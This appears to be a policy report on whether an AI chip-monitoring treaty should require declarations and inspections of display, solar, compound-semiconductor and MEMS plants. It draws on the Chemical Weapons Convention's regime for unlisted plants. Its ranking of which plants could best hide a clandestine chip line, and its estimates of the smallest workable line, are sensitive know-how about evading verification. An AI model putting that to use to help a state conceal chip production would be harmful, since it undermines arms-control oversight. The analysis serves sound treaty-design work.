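# Should a chip-monitoring treaty cover display, solar, compound-semiconductor and MEMS plants?

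## What would a chip-monitoring treaty watch, and why consider plants that make no AI chips?

A chip-monitoring treaty would require states to let others verify how many AI chips they make and where those chips go. Such treaties have been proposed, but none exists. An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models, and it is usually packaged with high-bandwidth memory, a stack of very fast memory chips. Advocates of a treaty want limits on AI development that rival governments can check. Chips are easier to check than software because training a leading model takes thousands of them, they are expensive, and few companies can make them.

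Inspectors would spend much of their time at fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers. Plants that make displays, solar cells, compound semiconductors and micro-mechanical devices (MEMS) produce no AI chips, but they use similar clean buildings and some of the same gases and machines. The question is whether states should have to declare these plants to an inspectorate and accept occasional visits, in case one of them hides a chip line.

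### How a logic chip is made

A logic chip performs computations, while other chips store data, emit light, switch power or act as sensors. It is made on a small patch of a wafer, which is a disc of very pure crystalline silicon. In modern fabs, the wafer is 30 centimetres across and less than a millimetre thick. The fab forms transistors in the wafer's surface, then adds patterned layers of metal wiring on top, one at a time.

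Every layer goes through roughly the same cycle. A machine first deposits a thin film, sometimes only a few atoms thick. Another machine coats the film with a light-sensitive resist, and a lithography scanner projects the pattern of a mask onto it. A developer fluid washes away part of the resist, and another tool etches the exposed film, mostly with reactive gases. Between these steps, other tools implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, polish the surface flat, clean it and measure the result. An advanced chip needs dozens of these layers and more than a thousand steps, which take around three months. Each layer has to line up with the one beneath it to within a few nanometres.

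Lithography largely determines how fine the pattern can be. Chipmakers name each generation of process after a length, such as 28 or 5 nanometres. The label no longer matches any dimension on the chip, but a smaller number still means denser and more efficient circuits. The most advanced fabs use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, from scanners that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Older scanners can reach some of the same densities if the fab exposes a layer several times, but this takes longer and spoils more chips.

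The fab tests the finished wafer, then sends it to be sawn into individual dies and packaged. AI chips are hard to package because the processor has to sit beside its memory stacks on a base with extremely fine wiring. The logic, memory and packaging often come from plants in different countries.

### What the four industries make

Display plants make the panels in televisions, laptops and phones. They deposit and pattern thin transistors on sheets of glass that can exceed nine square metres. These transistors switch the pixels on and off. The process is much like the one described above, but the patterns are about a hundred times coarser than the finest on a leading logic chip.

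Solar plants start from silicon wafers too. They treat the surface so that light drives a current through it, coat it, and print metal contacts onto it using a method similar to screen printing. A standard cell has no fine pattern, so most solar lines don't need a lithography scanner.

Compound semiconductors, such as gallium nitride and silicon carbide, consist of more than one element. They go into LEDs, radio amplifiers and the power electronics of electric cars. The plants grow crystal layers on wafers that are usually smaller than a logic fab's, then pattern and etch the layers.

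The last group makes micro-electro-mechanical systems, or MEMS, which are tiny sensors and moving parts such as the accelerometer and microphones in a phone. MEMS plants are the most similar to logic fabs, because many of them process silicon wafers with lithography, deposition and etching tools from the same suppliers.

Display, solar, compound-semiconductor and MEMS plants resemble chip fabs more in their support systems than in their manufacturing precision. They need filtered air, very clean water, hazardous gases and steady electricity, though solar lines have looser requirements than the others. These support systems are a large part of what an analyst sees on a satellite image.

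### What the proposals ask of chip factories

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards AI far smarter than humans as a threat to human survival. Under their treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs, gathers AI chips into monitored data centres and watches the production of new ones.

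Under Article VI of the draft, an inspectorate called the Coalition Technical Body would monitor plants "producing or potentially producing AI chips". It would monitor production from the fabrication of logic dies and high-bandwidth memory through testing, packaging and assembly, then track each new chip until it is installed in a declared data centre. Any production it cannot track would have to stop. The United States and China could also jointly cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that no member builds up the capacity to break out of the agreement quickly.

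None of the draft's fifteen articles mentions displays, solar cells, compound semiconductors or MEMS, either to set duties for those industries or to exempt them. Whether the treaty covers their plants depends mostly on the word "potentially", and Scher and colleagues leave the definition of a production facility to an unwritten annex. On a narrow reading, a potential producer is a fab that already runs a fine enough process for some other product, such as smartphone chips. The draft's definitions favour this reading because they treat AI chips as a subset of chips made at 28 nanometres or finer, so a plant that cannot reach 28 nanometres cannot make an AI chip in the treaty's sense. A wider reading would cover any plant that its owner could convert, which might include a good part of the four industries.

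The draft also treats plants differently from data centres. Each state must hand over a register of its AI chip clusters within 120 days of entry into force and update it at least every 90 days. The register must list locations, quantities and, where the state has them, serial numbers. Article VI requires no equivalent register of factories. The inspectorate "determines" which plants matter, but it is unclear how it would do so for a plant that no state has to report. The annex might fix this.

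Two other provisions would indirectly affect adjacent plants. Under the first, if a monitored fab closes or changes its business, inspectors oversee the change and monitoring then ends. A logic fab that switched to MEMS or power devices would no longer be monitored, even though its clean rooms, staff and perhaps some of its tools would still be in place. Under the second, Washington and Beijing must both consent to any transfer of AI chip manufacturing equipment between members, and the draft defines such equipment to include deposition and etching machines. Whether an LED maker would need that consent to buy an etcher is also left to an annex.

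Scher and colleagues consider one version of the treaty that would require watching plants that make no AI chips. If monitoring production proved infeasible, they write, states could ban new AI chips altogether. Inspectors would then still have to check that the remaining chip plants made only other kinds of chip. They have chip fabs in mind, but a display or MEMS plant would raise the same sort of doubt about what it was making.

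In an earlier survey of methods, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) similarly recommend tracking chips through their supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres. They argue that hidden data centres may be hard to detect and that developers are learning to spread one training run across many sites, whereas the supply chain is narrow. Inspectors could establish where the chips are at the outset, for instance by monitoring fabs, and track them from then on. But this approach would miss chips made in a fab that inspectors don't know about.

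### Correct declarations and complete ones

Inspectors who receive a declaration have to find out whether its contents are true and whether anything is missing. Nuclear inspectors call these correctness and completeness, and checking each takes quite different work.

Checking that a declaration is correct is much like auditing. At a declared fab, inspectors could compare the wafers that go in with the chips that come out, look at how many dies fail testing, and match serial numbers against deliveries. They know where to go, and the operator expects them. To check that the declaration is complete, they would have to look for undeclared fabs without knowing where to start. Even a good audit of the declared fabs can reveal little about a production line in another province that buys its wafers and gases separately.

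The four industries matter almost entirely for completeness, because their plants could help a state hide AI chip production. A state making AI chips in secret would have to explain a large cleanroom, deliveries of dangerous gases and a heavy power supply, and a display or MEMS plant would account for all three. The state could put the hidden production line inside or beside such a plant, or use the plant as the nominal buyer of machines that end up elsewhere. Some of the four industries would help a violator much more than others.

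Scher and colleagues make the same distinction for data centres, though without those terms. Each government must find the chip clusters on its own territory, and other governments must then be satisfied that it has neither missed nor hidden any. Aluminium smelters draw about as much electricity as very large data centres, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit all of them to make sure that none has become a data centre in disguise. The smelters would be inspected only because they resemble data centres. Scher and colleagues do not extend the idea to plants that resemble fabs.

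A rough calculation suggests why a treaty should consider plants that make no AI chips. The draft measures computing power in units of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022. About 60 of its 814-square-millimetre dies fit on a 30-centimetre wafer, so if half work, one wafer yields 30 chips. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100 H100s running for about 117 days could complete a training run of the size the treaty prohibits. Making those 100 chips would take four wafers, and a large commercial fab starts tens of thousands of wafers a month.

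So a hidden line could run at far below commercial volume and fit in a corner of a legitimate plant. However, the calculation assumes favourable conditions for the violator: a 5-nanometre-class process, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. A line on an older process would have to make many more chips to do the same work. A small line also needs nearly as many kinds of machine as a large one, because even four wafers have to pass through every kind of tool in the sequence. Those tools are hard to obtain, which is the main reason to think that the narrow supply chain makes hidden fabs unlikely.

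The draft's other way to find what a state has left out is the challenge inspection, which one state demands because it suspects another of a breach. Access must follow within 24 hours, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. But each inspection requires credible information about a violation and a consensus of the treaty's executive council, whose founding members are the United States and China, so as written, either could veto an inspection of its own plants. The strongest argument for putting adjacent plants on a list is that routine visits to declared plants would need no accusation and, if the treaty provided for them in advance, no vote. The arguments against it are that the visits would cost money, put trade secrets at risk, and burden China most, since it has the largest display and solar industries.

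### Where diplomacy stands

As of December 2026, governments are a long way from negotiating a chip-monitoring treaty. At their Washington summit in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI incidents, though it was unclear which incidents would qualify (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed global rules for AI while Xi called for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). According to the US Treasury secretary, they did agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) quotes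 analysts who count new American curbs on AI chips among the strains on the détente. Scher and colleagues outline a possible path to their treaty that begins with joint statements on forbidden uses and some tracking of chips, then adds secure communication channels, and reaches talks on monitoring chip production only at its third stage. The military understanding and the incident channel resemble parts of the first two stages.

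## How useful would each kind of plant be to a state hiding chip production?

A treaty should impose declarations and visits only on plants that would help a violator. The building of a display, solar, compound-semiconductor or MEMS plant could hide chip-making tools brought in from elsewhere, or the plant's own tools could do part of the chip production. An industry can be useful in one of these ways and nearly useless in the other.

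### Buildings that chipmakers want, and tools they don't

The best evidence of how useful the buildings would be comes from ordinary property sales in Taiwan. In August 2024 TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced logic chips, agreed to buy a display plant in Tainan from the panel maker Innolux for about US$530 million, according to the Taipei Times (2024). The trade paper DIGITIMES reports that TSMC wanted the plant mainly for CoWoS, its method of packaging a processor beside its memory. It also reports that the packaging company Powertech bought a plant from another panel maker, AUO, for memory and packaging work. Kuo and Chen wrote in DIGITIMES that by February 2026 the memory makers Micron and SK Hynix were also interested in old display plants.

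These buyers save time by taking over old panel plants, which already have cleanrooms, steady power, ultrapure water and waste treatment (DIGITIMES calls this infrastructure "ready-to-go"). A new advanced packaging plant usually takes three to five years to build, plus environmental approvals. The display tools seem to matter much less to the buyers, since Kuo and Chen report that Innolux planned to clear the equipment as well as the staff out of two plants during 2026.

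All of these conversions were for packaging or memory. A logic fab has stricter building requirements, especially for a floor that hardly vibrates under the lithography scanners. The sales therefore make it plausible that a display plant could house a logic line, but don't prove it.

Packaging is also the one step in making an AI chip where display tools themselves might be useful. In 2022 an Innolux executive told DIGITIMES that one of the company's older display lines was well suited to making the wiring layers inside chip packages. Nikon now sells a packaging machine that uses the lens system from its display machines and prints lines 1 micrometre wide on panels up to 600 millimetres square. The densest wiring under today's AI chips is finer, at around 0.4 micrometres, so a display line could at best make the coarser kinds of package.

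Even so, treaty drafters should take packaging seriously, because packaging capacity has lately been scarcer than logic capacity. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips used about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025, but only about 10% of its advanced logic capacity. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already counts packaging as a stage of AI chip production, so it would cover a display maker that packaged AI chips, whatever the rules for adjacent plants.

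### Six points of comparison

The table compares a leading logic fab with plants in the four industries. A cleanroom's ISO class limits the particles in its air, and each step up the scale allows ten times as many. The display figures for glass size and line width come from two Nikon documents, *FX-88S FPD Lithography System* and *FX Series General Catalog*. The other entries are typical values, and individual plants vary a good deal.

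| | Advanced logic | Display | Solar cells (crystalline silicon) | Compound semiconductors | MEMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanroom (ISO class) | 1–3 around the wafer, 5–6 in the room | 4–6 | 7–8 or looser | 5–7 | 5–6 |
| Substrate | Silicon disc, 300 mm | Glass sheet, for example 2,200 × 2,500 mm | Thin silicon square, mostly 182–210 mm | Disc, mostly 100–200 mm, often not silicon | Silicon disc, mostly 150–200 mm |
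| Finest printed line | About 15 nm | 1,500–2,200 nm | 20,000 nm or more | About 100–1,000 nm, finer in some radio chips | About 500 nm or more; 130–180 nm where the plant also makes circuits |
| Tools in common with logic | – | Same kinds of process, but machines sized for glass | Furnaces and deposition tools of related design | Some etchers, deposition tools and older lithography | Most kinds of tool, in older and smaller versions |
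| Contamination that would harm logic | – | Alkali metals from glass, stray metals | Silver, loose control of other metals | Gold, gallium, arsenic | Gold, potassium from etching baths |
| Utilities | 100 megawatts or more at a large fab, ultrapure water, toxic gases | Similar in kind and often in scale | Heavy power use and much silane gas, less pure water | Smaller scale; hydrogen, ammonia, sometimes arsine | Smaller scale; many of the same gases |

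The four industries differ most from logic chipmaking in their lithography. Nikon's machine for large glass display panels prints lines 1.5 micrometres wide and aligns one layer with the next to within 0.4 micrometres. A 5-nanometre-class chip needs both figures to be about a hundred times smaller. No adjustment would make the display machine that precise, because it projects its mask at full size through a row of lenses, while a chip scanner shrinks the pattern fourfold.

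The draft treaty's 28-nanometre limit for advanced chips is far easier to reach than 5 nanometres, but it still requires lines around 45 nanometres wide. Chipmakers print these with immersion scanners, which put a film of water between the lens and the wafer. None of the four industries needs such a scanner for its ordinary products. Some makers of radio chips draw finer lines with an electron beam, but the beam writes the pattern bit by bit, which is far too slow for making large dies in quantity. So a plant in any of these industries would have to add at least one machine that its ordinary products don't need before it could make an AI chip as the draft defines one.

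The shape of the substrate matters almost as much. Chip-making tools are built to grip, align and heat discs of one size, so they can't handle a sheet of display glass the size of a garage door or a square solar wafer about 0.15 millimetres thick. MEMS plants and some compound-semiconductor plants use round silicon wafers, mostly 200 millimetres across, while the scanners for leading processes accept only 300-millimetre wafers. Wafer size isn't a reliable dividing line, however, because industries can change the size they use. Infineon, a German chipmaker, has already produced gallium nitride power devices on 300-millimetre wafers, using equipment from its silicon lines.

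A plant's cleanroom class is a limited guide to how useful the plant would be for hidden chip production. In a modern logic fab, the cleanest air is inside the tools and the sealed pods that carry the wafers, so the surrounding room may be no cleaner than the one in a display plant. Solar cell lines are usually much less clean than either, and a violator would have to rebuild the air handling.

Contamination makes a plant's tools harder to use for logic chips, but it doesn't make the building much worse as cover. Gold atoms diffuse quickly through silicon and ruin transistors, and potassium and sodium drift through the insulating layers. A MEMS or LED line that uses these materials is therefore a poor place to process logic wafers, and sharing its tools would be worse. The problem disappears if the logic line has its own sealed rooms and tools in the same building.

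### A ranking

Three of the industries are too varied to rank as a whole. The ranking below runs from most to least useful to a violator, based on both the cover and the tools each kind of plant would provide.

1. MEMS plants that also make ordinary silicon circuits. These plants own nearly the whole sequence of tools, process round silicon wafers and employ people who know how to build transistors. Their circuits are usually several generations too coarse for AI chips, so lithography is the main thing missing.
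2. Display plants that make the transistor layer on the glass. The building and its utilities are excellent cover, and the tools might do for some packaging, but they are useless for logic.
3. MEMS plants without circuit production, and compound-semiconductor plants that work on silicon wafers of 200 millimetres or more. They have many of the etching and deposition tools, though the sequence has large gaps.
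4. Compound-semiconductor plants on smaller wafers of other materials, such as most LED makers. Much of their money goes into crystal-growth reactors that a standard logic process doesn't need.
5. Solar cell plants. They are large and use a lot of power and silane, but the air is too dirty and the tools are built for the wrong kind of wafer.
6. Solar module assembly. Workers there solder finished cells together and seal them under glass. There is no wafer processing and often no cleanroom, so a treaty has almost no reason to include these plants.

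The order of the top two, MEMS plants and display plants, is debatable. A display plant is the better building for hiding chip production, and it would rank first if satellite images were the main concern. The case for putting MEMS first is that tools are much harder to obtain than floor space. An order for another silicon-wafer etcher looks normal from a MEMS company with a circuit line, but it would look unusual from a display company, which makes its products on glass. Display plants should rank first, however, if treaty drafters worry more about hidden packaging than hidden logic.

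A plant's industry is also a poor guide to whether it could make chips, because some MEMS plants have a circuit line and others don't. Those that do are already fabs in the ordinary sense, so a treaty would have to base its declaration requirement on the wafers and tools on site.

A state could hide chip production in a converted warehouse or a new building, which no list of adjacent plants would include. This weakens the case for covering the lowest-ranked plants, where the state would have to replace nearly everything anyway. It weakens the case for covering the highest-ranked plants less, because they would give the state a reason to buy chip-making tools that a warehouse or new building would not.

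### How much hidden output would matter

Nuclear inspectors check states' accounts of nuclear material through regular on-site measurements, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes. They plan this work around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, which determines how small a loss they must be able to detect. The International Atomic Energy Agency sets it at 8 kilograms for plutonium. A chip-monitoring treaty would need a similar threshold, measured in chips.

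Suppose the figure were 100,000 chips a year, each with one large die like the one in Nvidia's H100. The method that Epoch AI uses to estimate demand for wafers gives

wafers = chips × dies per chip ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield).

A 300-millimetre wafer with 62 dies and a die yield of 60% gives about 37 good dies. Ignoring packaging losses, making 100,000 chips takes about 2,700 wafers, or 225 a month for a year.

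The assumptions are reasonably sound. Cerebras, a company that makes wafer-sized AI chips, counts 72 full dies of the H100's size on a wafer, while simple geometry with a 3-millimetre unusable rim gives about 60. Yield is less certain. Cerebras cites a reported rate of about one defect per 1,000 square millimetres for TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which would leave only about 44% of such large dies flawless. But designers include spare cores and sell dies with a few faults, so a 60% yield is plausible. For Nvidia's more recent B200, Epoch AI models die yields between 40% and 70%, with 60% most likely. Across that range, the number of wafers needed is about 190 to 340 a month. Packaging losses add little for chips like the H100, because the mature form of CoWoS packaging succeeds at least 95% of the time.

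The design of current chips affects the number of wafers needed more than any of these factors. The B200 joins two dies of about 800 square millimetres each, and its successor, Blackwell Ultra, keeps the two-die design, according to NVIDIA. A failed package therefore wastes two good dies, and Epoch AI estimates the packaging yield for this design at 65% to 95%. If the yield is 80%, making 100,000 of these chips takes about 6,700 wafers, or 560 a month for a year.

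Counting chips is misleading here, though, because a B200 has about 2.3 times the computing power of an H100. The draft treaty counts in H100-equivalents, so it would treat 44,000 B200s as the same quantity as 100,000 H100s. Per H100-equivalent, the B200 needs hardly more silicon than the H100.

Older processes produce much slower chips for the same die area. Epoch AI estimates in its analysis of Huawei that the company's Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. TrendForce cites reports that the chip reaches about 80% of an H100's speed and that Huawei's yield has risen to nearly 40%. Nvidia's 2017 V100, made on a 12-nanometre process, had a die the same size as the H100's but only about an eighth of its speed.

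| Design | Chips for 100,000 H100-equivalents | Assumed yield | Wafers a year | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one die | 100,000 | 60% | 2,700 | 225 |
| B200, two dies | 44,000 | 60%, then 80% in packaging | 3,000 | 250 |
| Ascend 910C, two dies | 124,000 | 40% | 7,900 | 660 |
| V100, one die | 790,000 | 60% | 21,300 | 1,770 |

The 225 wafers would be half a percent of the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively puts that capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. A half-percent error in the accounts of one declared fab could therefore matter as much as a hidden line. If the treaty's money is limited, it should probably go to good auditing at the declared fabs before visits to MEMS plants.

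### Is 100,000 the right quantity?

How useful each kind of plant would be depends on what the treaty forbids. A hundred H100s would take about 117 days to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations. In the same time, 1,000 H100s could reach 10^25 and 100,000 could reach 10^27. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds prohibitions at 10^24 in the draft treaty, at 10^25 in a plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and at 10^27 in the proposals of Miotti and colleagues and of Aguirre. Aguirre would also cap computing speed at the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s.

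A significant quantity of 100,000 chips is sensible for the loosest of these treaties but a thousand times too large for the strictest. One could define the significant quantity as the number of chips that could finish a forbidden run before inspectors found and stopped it. If inspectors took 117 days, the draft's limit would imply only 100 chips. If they took a year, it would imply about 32, which a single good wafer could supply. Under a limit that strict, any working line is a breach, so inspectors need to determine whether one exists rather than count wafers.

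Unlike the eight-kilogram figure for plutonium, the number would also shrink over time, because better algorithms reduce the computing power that a given capability needs. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that limits would have to fall as a result.

A larger figure could also be argued for, because hidden production matters less if a state already has a big hidden stock. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million of them to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which leaves perhaps a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, or roughly 3% of the world's computing stock. Another 100,000 a year looks modest next to these figures. But a treaty would begin with a search for existing chips, and the more of them that search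 found, the more useful a hidden production line would be to a violator.

Small quantities of chips would also be hard to find after they left the plant. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably identify data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is trying to hide them. They also conclude that 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling equipment. Scher and Thiergart give an example in which a training run spread across many sites could use as few as 5,000 chips at each.

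### The smallest workable line

A line making 225 wafers a month can't be scaled down in proportion from a commercial fab, because even a small line needs every kind of tool. Suppose an advanced chip needs 70 exposures and a scanner handles 200 wafers an hour. Running 70% of the time, one scanner makes about 100,000 exposures a month, enough for about 1,400 wafers. At 225 wafers, it would be idle for most of the month, as would many of the other machines. A fab also uses more than one type of scanner.

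The smallest complete line therefore has a capacity of perhaps 1,400 wafers a month, about six times the 225 needed. The larger scale helps inspectors, since the line takes up more room, uses more power and requires many more controlled purchases than they would expect for 225 wafers a month. But once the line ran properly, it could produce the dies for 100,000 H100-class chips in about two months.

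A hidden line would struggle to reach a 60% yield, because engineers achieve that by trying changes on very large numbers of wafers, and a hidden line would have fewer to learn from. According to TrendForce, Huawei took about a year to raise its yield from 20% to nearly 40%, even with the support of a major commercial chipmaker. At 20%, a hidden line would need some 670 wafers a month instead of 225, plus those used in tests. It would also need design software, specialised materials and experienced staff, which IAPS's *Introduction to AI Chip Making in China* lists among the essentials of AI chip production. No adjacent plant supplies all of these, though a MEMS plant with a circuit line would have some of the staff.

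Memory is another obstacle, but a less dependable one. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in five stacks, so 100,000 H100s need 500,000 stacks, which come from a different kind of fab. Epoch AI considers this memory the main bottleneck in Huawei's production. But a state can stockpile stacks. Epoch AI quotes a SemiAnalysis estimate that Samsung shipped around 7 million to Chinese companies in December 2024 alone, just before American export controls took effect. Huawei has also designed one version of its latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, to use what is probably a slower and more plentiful type of memory. A treaty drafter shouldn't rely on memory alone to rule out a hidden production line.

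The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a similar draft treaty, whose notes call the AI chip supply chain "hard to clandestinely replicate". Everything above supports that for now. Koopmanschap and Barten go further, saying that secret fabs can't make frontier AI chips today because the fabs would have to be too large and complex to hide. They expect this to change as the limits on computing fall. Even then, they argue, a secret fab would be easier to find than the small data centres that could break the same limit, so the search for data centres would fail first.

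If Koopmanschap and Barten are right, watching adjacent plants is a low priority. But their comparison leaves out how a hidden production line would affect inspections. They themselves note that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors have to search for hidden data centres only once, when the treaty begins. A working hidden line would supply new chips every month, so inspectors would have to keep searching. Using an adjacent plant would also spare the violator from constructing a suspicious building, one of the difficulties they have in mind, though the violator would still have to find the scanners.

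## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention treat plants that make nothing forbidden?

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for putting display or MEMS plants on a chip inspectorate's list. Its members must declare thousands of chemical plants that make no listed weapons chemical, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit a small, partly random selection of them each year. The Convention took effect in April 1997 and has 193 member states.

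### Three lists and a fourth class

Under the Convention, whether a toxic chemical counts as a weapon depends on what people mean to do with it. Chlorine is legal when a waterworks uses it to treat water, but it is a chemical weapon when someone drops a cylinder of it from a helicopter. Inspectors can't see intentions, so the negotiators also drew up three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that states have to report on.

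A background paper for a United Nations conference, OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), gives the criteria for each schedule. Schedule 1 contains toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that could go into weapons and have some legitimate uses, but industry doesn't make them in large quantities. Thiodiglycol, for example, can be used to make both mustard gas and some inks. Schedule 3 chemicals could also go into weapons, but industry makes them in bulk. Phosgene, for example, was a poison gas in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics.

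The fourth class, "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs), has no list of chemicals. It covers plants that produce ordinary organic chemicals in quantity. The table compares it with the schedules. The thresholds come from the Indian National Authority's *Chemical Industry Inspections*, a training manual for the officials who escort inspectors, and the numbers of sites and visits come from the OPCW's annual report for 2024 (OPCW, 2025).

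| Class | Declaration required above (per year) | Inspection possible above (per year) | Sites open to inspection, end of 2024 | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 grams, with exceptions | 100 grams, with exceptions | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes | 229 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 374 | 10 |
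| OCPF | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for some chemicals | 200 tonnes | 4,441 | 137 |

Negotiators added other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) to the Convention because its schedules cover chemicals, and a violator also needs equipment. Makers of drugs, pesticides and dyes often work in batches, using general-purpose reactors that can switch from one product to another. A plant that has never handled a scheduled chemical may have most of the reactors, pumps and waste treatment that a weapons programme would need, and employ chemists who could run it.

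The negotiators had good reason to worry about such plants. The German chemist Gerhard Schrader discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, in 1936 while looking for insecticides. In the 1980s Iraq made nerve agents at a complex near Samarra that it called the State Establishment for Pesticide Production. If inspectors went only to plants that reported scheduled chemicals, a violator would know to use a different plant. West Germany proposed brief checks of unlisted plants in 1988, four years before negotiators finished the text. The OPCW now describes OCPFs as plants that "may be capable of manufacturing chemical weapons-related materials".

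### Which sites are on the list

The rules for OCPFs are in Part IX of the treaty's technical annex, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. They apply to "discrete organic chemicals". The annex defines these elsewhere as all compounds of carbon except its oxides, its sulphides and metal carbonates, provided the compound is identifiable by name, by structure if known, and by registry number if it has one. "Discrete" means a specific compound, unlike a mixture such as petrol. The definition is broad enough to include aspirin, methanol and urea.

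A site goes on the list if it met either of two tests in the previous calendar year:

- It made more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled discrete organic chemicals in total.
- It contains at least one plant that made more than 30 tonnes of such a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. The treaty calls these "PSF" chemicals and plants, after the symbols of the three elements.

In both cases only production "by synthesis" counts, so a company that only blends or repackages chemicals has nothing to declare. The 200-tonne test applies to the combined total of everything made on the site, while the 30-tonne test applies to a single chemical made in a single plant, meaning a production unit within a larger site.

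The lower threshold applies to phosphorus, sulphur and fluorine because they occur in the main chemical weapons. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, VX contains phosphorus and sulphur, and mustard gas contains sulphur. A company that already makes phosphorus pesticides is likely to have suitable corrosion-resistant equipment and people who know the reactions. The treaty therefore treats a plant's product as evidence of what else the plant could make.

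Sites that produced only explosives or only hydrocarbons (compounds of just carbon and hydrogen) are exempt. The hydrocarbon exemption covers many oil refineries and petrochemical works, which are huge but poorly suited to making nerve agents.

The exemption for sites that make only hydrocarbons can be read in two ways. Suppose a petrochemical site makes a million tonnes of ethylene, a hydrocarbon, and 150 tonnes of acetone, which isn't one. Read literally, the treaty requires the site to declare itself, because ethylene is a discrete organic chemical and the site doesn't make hydrocarbons exclusively. But the Indian National Authority includes the exemptions in its definition of a discrete organic chemical, so only the acetone counts, and 150 tonnes is too little to require a declaration. A chip-monitoring treaty that exempted plants making "only" displays or solar cells would have the same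 problem at any site that also made other products.

### What the declaration contains

An OCPF declaration under Part IX is short. The state names the site and its owner or operator, gives the exact location, describes the main activities and estimates how many of the site's plants make the relevant chemicals. It reports total output in one of three ranges: under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, or over 10,000 tonnes. For PSF plants, it also reports how many there are and gives a range for each one's output, the lowest being under 200 tonnes.

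The company doesn't have to name its individual products or customers, or describe its reactors. The declaration therefore takes little work to prepare and is fairly harmless commercially, which matters because the OPCW sends the lists to any member state that asks for them. But the OPCW also knows little about a site's equipment until inspectors arrive.

Past output is a crude measure of what a plant could make. A urea works making more than 10,000 tonnes a year is on the list, although its equipment does one job and would be nearly useless for nerve agents. A versatile drug plant that made 25 tonnes of a fluorine compound and little else is not on the list, and neither is a well-equipped plant that stood idle all year. Member states are still discussing the boundaries of the class. According to the OPCW, their 2024 consultations covered topics including highly active drug ingredients, which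 companies make in small amounts, and production with biological processes.

States had to submit their first lists within 30 days of joining and must update them within 90 days of the start of each year. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), which covers the yearly reports on all four classes, shows that 21 of the 90 states that had activities to declare for 2024 and had filed by March 2026 missed the deadline. Kuwait was almost exactly a year late. Still, the lists are mostly up to date. The OPCW calculates in its annual report that states updated the entries for 99.5% of declarable OCPFs in 2024.

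### Short visits, after a three-year wait

Some declared OCPFs are exempt from inspection. Any site above the 200-tonne total can be inspected, but a site declared only because of its PSF plants can be inspected only if one of them made more than 200 tonnes of a PSF chemical. At the end of 2024, 4,441 of the 4,617 declarable OCPFs were inspectable. The other 176 are presumably small PSF producers, which is an odd group to exempt, since small, flexible plants working with phosphorus or fluorine are among those the negotiators had most reason to worry about.

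The general aim of a Part IX inspection is to check that activities on the site are consistent with the declaration. The particular aim is to verify that the site has no Schedule 1 chemical, and especially that nobody is making one. Inspectors don't certify that the plant could never make one.

The OPCW must give the government at least 120 hours' notice before the team reaches the site, and the inspection lasts no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. The plant can protect its trade secrets under managed access rules, which limit what inspectors see. The OPCW chooses the sites partly at random, within a yearly cap for each state.

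States had to submit their lists of OCPFs from the start, but inspections of those plants could begin only in the treaty's fourth year. In the meantime, the OPCW's Director-General had to report on how the declarations and the inspections of Schedule 2 and 3 plants were going. Member states could then stop or postpone the OCPF inspections, which would otherwise start automatically. The inspections started in 2000 (Gulay and Forman 2015, *Data Analytics and the CWC*).

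The inspections would go ahead by default unless a decision of the whole membership prevented them, so a group of reluctant states couldn't block them by withholding agreement.

### The scale of the system

OCPFs make up most of the Convention's industrial inspection system. The OPCW had 4,278 to choose from when it selected sites for its 2015 visits, according to Gulay and Forman. It planned 241 industry inspections for that year, 169 of them at OCPFs. By the end of 2024 there were 4,441 inspectable OCPFs in 80 states, making up 88% of all the industrial sites that inspectors could visit.

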